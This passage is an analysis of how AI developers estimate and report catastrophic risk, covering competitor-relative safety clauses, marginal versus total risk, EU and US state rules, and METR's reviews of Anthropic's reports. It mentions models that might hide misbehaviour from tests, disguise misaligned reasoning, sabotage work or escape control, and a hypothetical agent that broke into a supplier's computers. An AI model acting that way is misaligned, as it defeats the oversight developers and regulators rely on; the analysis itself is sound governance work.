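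Traders who know little about a developer's safeguards will tend to rely on what the developer says. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the company has a serious incident trades at 3 cents. The company then estimates the chance at 1% in a risk report, and the price falls to 1 cent. If the company cites that price as independent support in its next report, it is repeating its own estimate. Citing ten markets that all moved for the same reason would not make the support independent either.

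A price is more informative if traders set it before the developer published its estimate, or if it does not change afterwards. If, a month after the report, the contract still costs 5 cents, traders may know something that the developer has missed, or they may not trust the report. Both possibilities are worth investigating. The most useful contracts for a developer would cover events within the next year, such as whether outside researchers will defeat a particular filter. Those researchers know things that the developer does not, and the contract settles soon enough to check how accurate the price was.

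### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

Unlike the other events, a competitor's release can change the risk itself. It can also provide evidence about that risk. If a rival uses ordinary methods to give a model a dangerous skill, other developers should expect their own next models to acquire it. News of a rival's accident can be stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of a breach led Anthropic to look for similar breaches by its own models.

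Some developers have also written rivals' behaviour into their safety rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

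Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Meta used a stricter causal test, under which a model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that once two equally capable models are available, neither can reach the threshold.

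Williams and colleagues point out that before a developer can safely relax its own safeguards, it must establish that the rival's model is as capable as it thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the total risk. All three are hard to establish. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, even with full access to the model. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a developer under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate its rivals' protections.

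Even a correct comparison with a riskier model may not justify looser safeguards. Attackers may not know that the riskier model exists, or may find it awkward to use. In either case, looser safeguards on a well-known model would give them help they would not otherwise have had. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model, whoever made it. Williams and colleagues observe that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

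Both of the most explicit clauses have since been revised. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, promised to delay dangerous models only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

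The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to taking the stricter measures alone, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under the old clause, a careless rival could release Anthropic from a promise it had already made, whereas its strictest promises now depend from the outset on rivals being careful too. The practical effect may be similar, but readers can now see in advance which protections depend on other companies.

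OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still has the older kind of clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own, provided that:

- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

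These conditions are better than none. The last one prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a rival's level, but two developers could still lower theirs in turn if each took the other's latest level as its starting point. The clause also does not define "meaningfully".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the Preparedness Framework in use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the clause since. OpenAI has recently been more cautious than the clause requires. Its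 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

### How two developers can each report a small risk

Suppose developers A and B have built equally dangerous models, and everyone agrees on the yearly risk of a catastrophe:

| Models available | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Only A's or only B's | 1.0% |
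| Both | 1.2% |

The second model adds less risk than the first because most attackers need only one. Company A uses a baseline that already includes B's model, and reports that its own model adds 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 percentage points. B does the same and also reports 0.2. The two figures add up to 0.4 points, but the models together have raised the risk by 1.1, so 0.7 points appear in neither company's report.

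Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold all the owners liable anyway.

The developers argue that 0.2 points is the correct figure for the decision each of them faces. If A withdraws its model and B does not, A gives up its revenue, and perhaps its influence, while the risk falls only from 1.2% to 1.0%. Anthropic goes further and argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Suppose A's research lowers the risk from B's model by 0.3 points, and A could not do that research without a model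 on the market. A's presence then reduces the total risk, even though its model adds some.

The arithmetic is right, and a developer deciding alone needs it, but it assumes that B will continue whatever A does. B's decision may depend on A's. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B would also withdraw if A did. A's withdrawal would then lower the expected risk by 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.47 points, more than twice the figure A reported. The claim about safety research also needs its own evidence, because a company that wants to stay in business has an obvious reason to believe it.

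Not every risk follows the pattern in the table. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two models escapes is about 2%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. The figure for weapons is small because one model can replace another, so a developer cannot apply it to loss of control.

Small additions also accumulate. If eight more developers release similar models and each adds 0.2 percentage points, the yearly risk reaches 2.8%, even though each of the ten companies could truthfully report adding only 0.2. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog failing to notice that its water is slowly heating up.

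Developers could instead divide the total among themselves. In the two-developer case, each model adds 0.9 points if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second. Each developer's share is the average, 0.55 points, and the two shares add up to the full 1.1. This divides responsibility more fairly, but it does not show what would happen if A withdrew.

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It describes the situation as a collective action problem and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments. Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling regulation. An outside body that sets limits needs to know the total risk, which it cannot calculate from marginal figures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi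 notes that Anthropic's risk reports are meant to be candid about absolute risk even where the company adds little to it.

The two figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose A releases its model in January and B follows in June, and A responds by accepting a higher total risk than before:

| A's figures | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly risk | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Risk that A's model adds | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
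| Highest total that A will accept | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A's model is the same and the world has become more dangerous, but if A published only the middle row, readers would think the model had become much safer. If A reported only that the risk was "within acceptable limits" in both months, readers would not know that A had moved the limit.

A rival's release may change the risk that a developer adds, the total risk, or the amount of risk that the developer will tolerate. The developer should report each change separately, because the first two are estimates that outsiders can check against evidence about both models, while the third is a choice that the developer has to justify.

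## What to publish and who should check it

The main rules in the European Union, California and New York require large AI developers to assess and report on catastrophic risks. None requires a numerical range, and a developer can satisfy all of them with a phrase such as "very low".

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that covers catastrophic risks.

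Companies that sign the code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they may choose the format. The code's three examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a pairing of "X-Y%" with a range of damage in euros. Only the last uses numerical ranges. A company that chose it would not have to state the probability that the true value lies within each range, so readers could not tell a 50% range from a 99% one.

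The code sets stricter requirements for capability forecasts. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Outsiders could score these forecasts within a few years, which they cannot do with estimates of catastrophe. The Commission has discussed structured forecasting methods with the companies and is considering forecasts that combine estimates from across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

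Before releasing a model, a company must also apply a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguard failures and errors in the assessment, taking into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can hardly judge that accuracy without something like a calibration log. The code does not set the size of the margin. If a company accepts a risk of up to 1% and estimates it at 0.4%, it can release the model with a twofold margin but not with a threefold one.

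The company explains all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

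A company may have to update its report after a serious incident or a material change in the model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. This covers much of what a revision log should contain, but the company does not have to separate new evidence from corrected errors or new definitions.

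The AI Office sees the full Model Report, but companies publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. How well the full report is checked therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough staff. The experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

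When a large developer releases a new model, California law requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to the Office. Legislators wrote that they wanted "standardized" reporting, but they did not set a common format for stating a risk.

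The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This may make companies wary of publishing numbers, since a vague phrase is harder to prove false. But a catastrophe would not show that an honest range of 0.02% to 3% had been misleading. A company would face more legal risk if it published that range while its assessors' private estimates averaged 10%.

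New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March. The text from the New York State Senate closely follows California's, including the ban on misleading statements, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's regulator must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks, while California lets the developer choose a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

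| Rules | What the developer must report about the risk | Numerical range | When it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity, in words or numbers | Optional | Before release, after material changes, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments and their results | Not required | With each new or substantially modified model; normally every three months for internal use |
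| New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of its assessments and their results | Not required | The same, with any other schedule subject to the regulator's agreement |

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

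The Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a company had followed every step of its procedure without learning whether "very low" was a reasonable description of the risk. New York may come closer to checking the description itself. It has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems independently and help the regulator review companies' frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers).

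### What developers' own frameworks contain

Because the laws leave so much to developers, developers' published safety frameworks largely determine how they state a risk. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, is still at an early stage.

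The framework contains no numerical ranges. OpenAI expresses its estimates through risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the tiers mainly describe what a model can do. In the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A reader who knows a model is in that tier still does not know how likely an attack is.

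OpenAI responds to uncertainty mainly by being cautious. It treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because users may later draw more capability from the model with better tools. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI's framework has a slightly looser rule on updates than the EU code. Under the code, a company may skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the capabilities "have not materially changed", which leaves out tendencies and tools. It would still have to update the report if some other change undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

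Under OpenAI's framework, the company deploys a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. But the framework does not define acceptable risk as a probability, so the public could not infer from a decision to release or hold back a model how likely that model is to cause harm.

Google DeepMind based its February 2025 framework, since revised, on "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in ways the company can foresee. The company planned tests that would give a warning before a model reached such a level, and committed to assessing the likelihood of these capabilities and risks "where appropriate". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticised the framework for assigning no probabilities and not allowing for tests that fail to give a warning. Anthropic's risk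 reports go further by rating the risk itself, though only in words.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

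| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from every company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis has the lowest score in the last column, so developers can learn less from one another about it than about the other areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed.

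All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm a company will accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders could not use even a good range to judge whether the company should release the model.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. Their standard came from an earlier paper whose lead author is on the team, so companies that disagree with it will dispute the scores. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and OpenAI's May 2026 framework.

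### Who gains from a low or a high estimate

A company has several reasons to publish a low estimate. Customers and investors may prefer a product that looks safe. A higher estimate can also trigger expensive safeguards or, under the EU code, prevent a release. If something goes wrong, a lawyer can cite a high estimate as proof that the company knew of the danger.

The legal penalties for understating a risk are small by comparison. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue above $500 million would lose less than 0.2% of a year's revenue to the first fine. If a reassuring rating brought forward a launch worth $50 million and carried a one in ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine would be only $100,000. Damage to its reputation or a lawsuit after an accident would probably deter the company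 more.

High estimates of risk can bring publicity and political advantage. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is. A large developer might use a high estimate to argue for strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Campaigners who want governments to halt AI development also have a reason to prefer high estimates, as do researchers who raise money to study the danger.

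Readers therefore cannot correct for bias by doubling every company's figure. It is better to reduce the influence of these motives on the estimate. Assessors can record their ranges before managers decide on a release, and the company can keep the assessors' pay independent of the launch date.

The EU code supports this separation. A company can comply by making a senior executive responsible for monitoring risk management and giving that person no responsibility for research or products. Few companies had described such a post when Stelling and colleagues examined their frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%.

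A company can also mislead without publishing a false number. It can define catastrophe narrowly, report only the risk it adds beyond what its rivals already pose, or give a range so wide that no result could contradict it. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would miss all of these.

### The risk of dangers that nobody tested for

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the omissions in safety frameworks imply more confidence than developers can justify. They wrote as individuals in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

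A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities and tests for each, and requires safeguards if a test is positive. If every test is negative, the company goes ahead. It has then accepted the risk that the tests missed something and the risk from dangers not on the list, without estimating either. Collman and colleagues show this by adding the missing words to companies' own sentences. For example, Google DeepMind wrote of safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, when it could only mean models it had assessed as reaching one.

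A calculation shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a company tests for four dangerous capabilities, each with a 20% chance of being present, and each test misses a capability that is present 10% of the time but never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance that a capability is present is:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Suppose a company tests a model for four dangerous capabilities, and before testing, each independently has a 20% chance of being present. If each test has a 10% chance of missing a capability the model has, the chance that the model has at least one of the four after four negative results is about 9%. If each test has a 30% chance of missing it, the figure is about 25%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if the company publishes only "all tests negative", and neither figure includes capabilities it did not test for.

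The essay's best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding is not a reason to leave a risk out, though a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would be.

They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of safeguards, the error rates of tests and the amount of risk the developers will accept. If a company cannot publish these, they would accept disclosure to auditors and regulators who have the power to stop dangerous work.

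Some of this criticism is out of date because the five frameworks it covers are from December 2023 to March 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers harm through unlisted pathways separately, and the company now rates the total risk, though still in words rather than numbers.

A developer could reply that it can be careful without a number by applying strict safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A made-up probability for unknown dangers would not improve that rule and might give a guess undeserved authority, as happened with the 1975 reactor study. Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute any numbers developers publish, and see that as much of the reason to publish them.

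The reply works for dangers a company can name and test for. But "cannot rule out" still needs a level of confidence, and a safeguard against biological weapons may not protect against a danger nobody has listed. Labelling a wide range as weakly supported would also avoid most of the false authority.

Collman and colleagues are less convincing when they predict that honest estimates would reveal an unacceptable level of risk. They call the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster "very high", but that is also a verbal label, and they would need to support it with the same kind of estimate they ask of developers.

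### How outside review works

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's early 2026 reports show what an outsider can add. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report and other material. For the section on automated research, METR received additional non-public material and also used some information from an earlier review. This access matters because someone who reads only the public version cannot tell whether a deleted passage would have strengthened or weakened the argument.

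METR first set out Anthropic's argument. It then assessed the evidence and the reasoning separately from the conclusion:

| Subject | Presentation of the evidence | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Generally clear, with room for more analysis | Several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments | METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
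| Automated research | One missing survey answer counted as a negative | Significant problems, including a threat that the argument left out | METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

A single overall verdict would have hidden the most useful finding. Readers told only that METR agreed would have thought the section on automated research was sound, and readers told only that METR found the evidence inadequate might have concluded that the model was dangerous.

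The agreement also does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model, because the model's later record in public use partly persuaded METR. If Anthropic used the same argument for a much more capable model, it would again have to decide on the release without such a record.

METR mostly recommended gathering more information. It wanted Anthropic to investigate evaluation awareness more deeply, and the possibility that a model disguises misaligned reasoning. It also asked the company to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress in automated research.

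A company could correct its report after a critical review and then cite the reviewer's approval of the new version. METR makes this harder by keeping its review of the original version public. It also promised a further review if the company's public version contained unexpected changes that affected METR's opinion.

#### Who controls publication

A review is less informative if the company can block its publication. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a company's risk report is seriously flawed. Reviewers give a favourable verdict on 90% of sound reports and 40% of flawed ones. If the company commissions one review and it is favourable, the chance that the report is flawed falls to 16%.

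Now suppose the company secretly commissions three independent reviews and publishes only the most favourable. A flawed report has a 78% chance of getting at least one favourable verdict, so the published review lowers the chance of a flaw only to 25%. Readers cannot tell the two situations apart unless the company announces every review before it begins. If the company then blocks a review, readers will notice that it never appeared.

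Under the EU code, a company may not delay or block publication by independent evaluators for more than 30 business days if they study a model after its release and follow the company's disclosure procedure. There are exceptions for unusual cases, such as findings that would materially increase the risk. Reviewers whose reports go into a Model Report are supposed to keep control over publication, but existing confidentiality agreements still apply. A reviewer should therefore settle the terms before receiving any private material, and publish those terms with the review.

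METR's reviews included serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence. But a company that invites a reviewer usually decides what to show them and can choose someone else next time. The code's definition of an independent evaluator addresses only part of this problem, by excluding anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through its management.

No single outsider can check everything. A technical reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the range. An auditor can confirm that the assessors recorded their estimates before the release decision and that the company disclosed every review it commissioned. Governments should decide how much risk the public bears, and for that they need to see the estimate, the total risk and the company's own limit.

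### A model statement

The company with the coding agent could put all of this on one page. Suppose it now worries that its agents might contribute to a disaster by acting against instructions. Its assessors consider two cases. If the company's tests and monitoring reveal serious misbehaviour, they put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.2% on average. If the tests and monitoring miss it, which they think has a 15% chance, they put the yearly chance at 5%. The overall probability is:

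85% × 0.2% + 15% × 5% ≈ 0.9%

The company's statement might then look like this, with all the numbers invented:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2026, using evidence up to 15 November |
| Quantity and period | The chance that our agents, acting against instructions, contribute to a single incident in 2027 that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage |
| Range and coverage | 0.02% to 3%. We think there is an 80% chance that the true value lies in this range. Our average estimate is 0.9%, or about one in 110. |
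| Basis | Separate estimates from 20 staff members and outside assessors, who saw our test results and a year of customer records. Only 13 of our last 20 ranges with 80% coverage contained the result, so we widened this one. |
| Main assumptions | There is an 85% chance that our tests and monitoring reveal serious misbehaviour. Customers run about as many sessions as in 2026, and the agents get no new kinds of access. |
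| Confidence in the evidence | Weak. Our agents have never caused an incident of this size, and a model might hide misbehaviour from our tests. |
| Absolute risk | We put the chance of such an incident in 2027 involving any developer's agents at 4%. |
| Marginal risk | We add 0.3 percentage points to the total if our customers would otherwise use rivals' agents, and 0.9 points if they would use none. |
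| Change since the last version | In June our average estimate for 2027 was 0.5%. We added 0.1 points to correct an error, because we had overlooked a platform that our contractors use. We added 0.3 points for new evidence: in September an agent broke into a supplier's computers, which we consider twice as likely if our tests miss serious misbehaviour. The definition has not changed. |
| What would raise it | A harmful action that an agent tries to hide would raise the average to about 4%. Twice as many sessions would roughly double it, and we would record that as a change in use. |
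| What would lower it | Six months without a serious incident would lower the average to about 0.8%. A trial in which outsiders fail to get planted misbehaviour past our monitoring would lower it to about 0.5%. |
| Outside review | We announced one review in advance and could not block its publication. The reviewer saw all the material our assessors used, found the range reasonable and agreed that the evidence was weak. |
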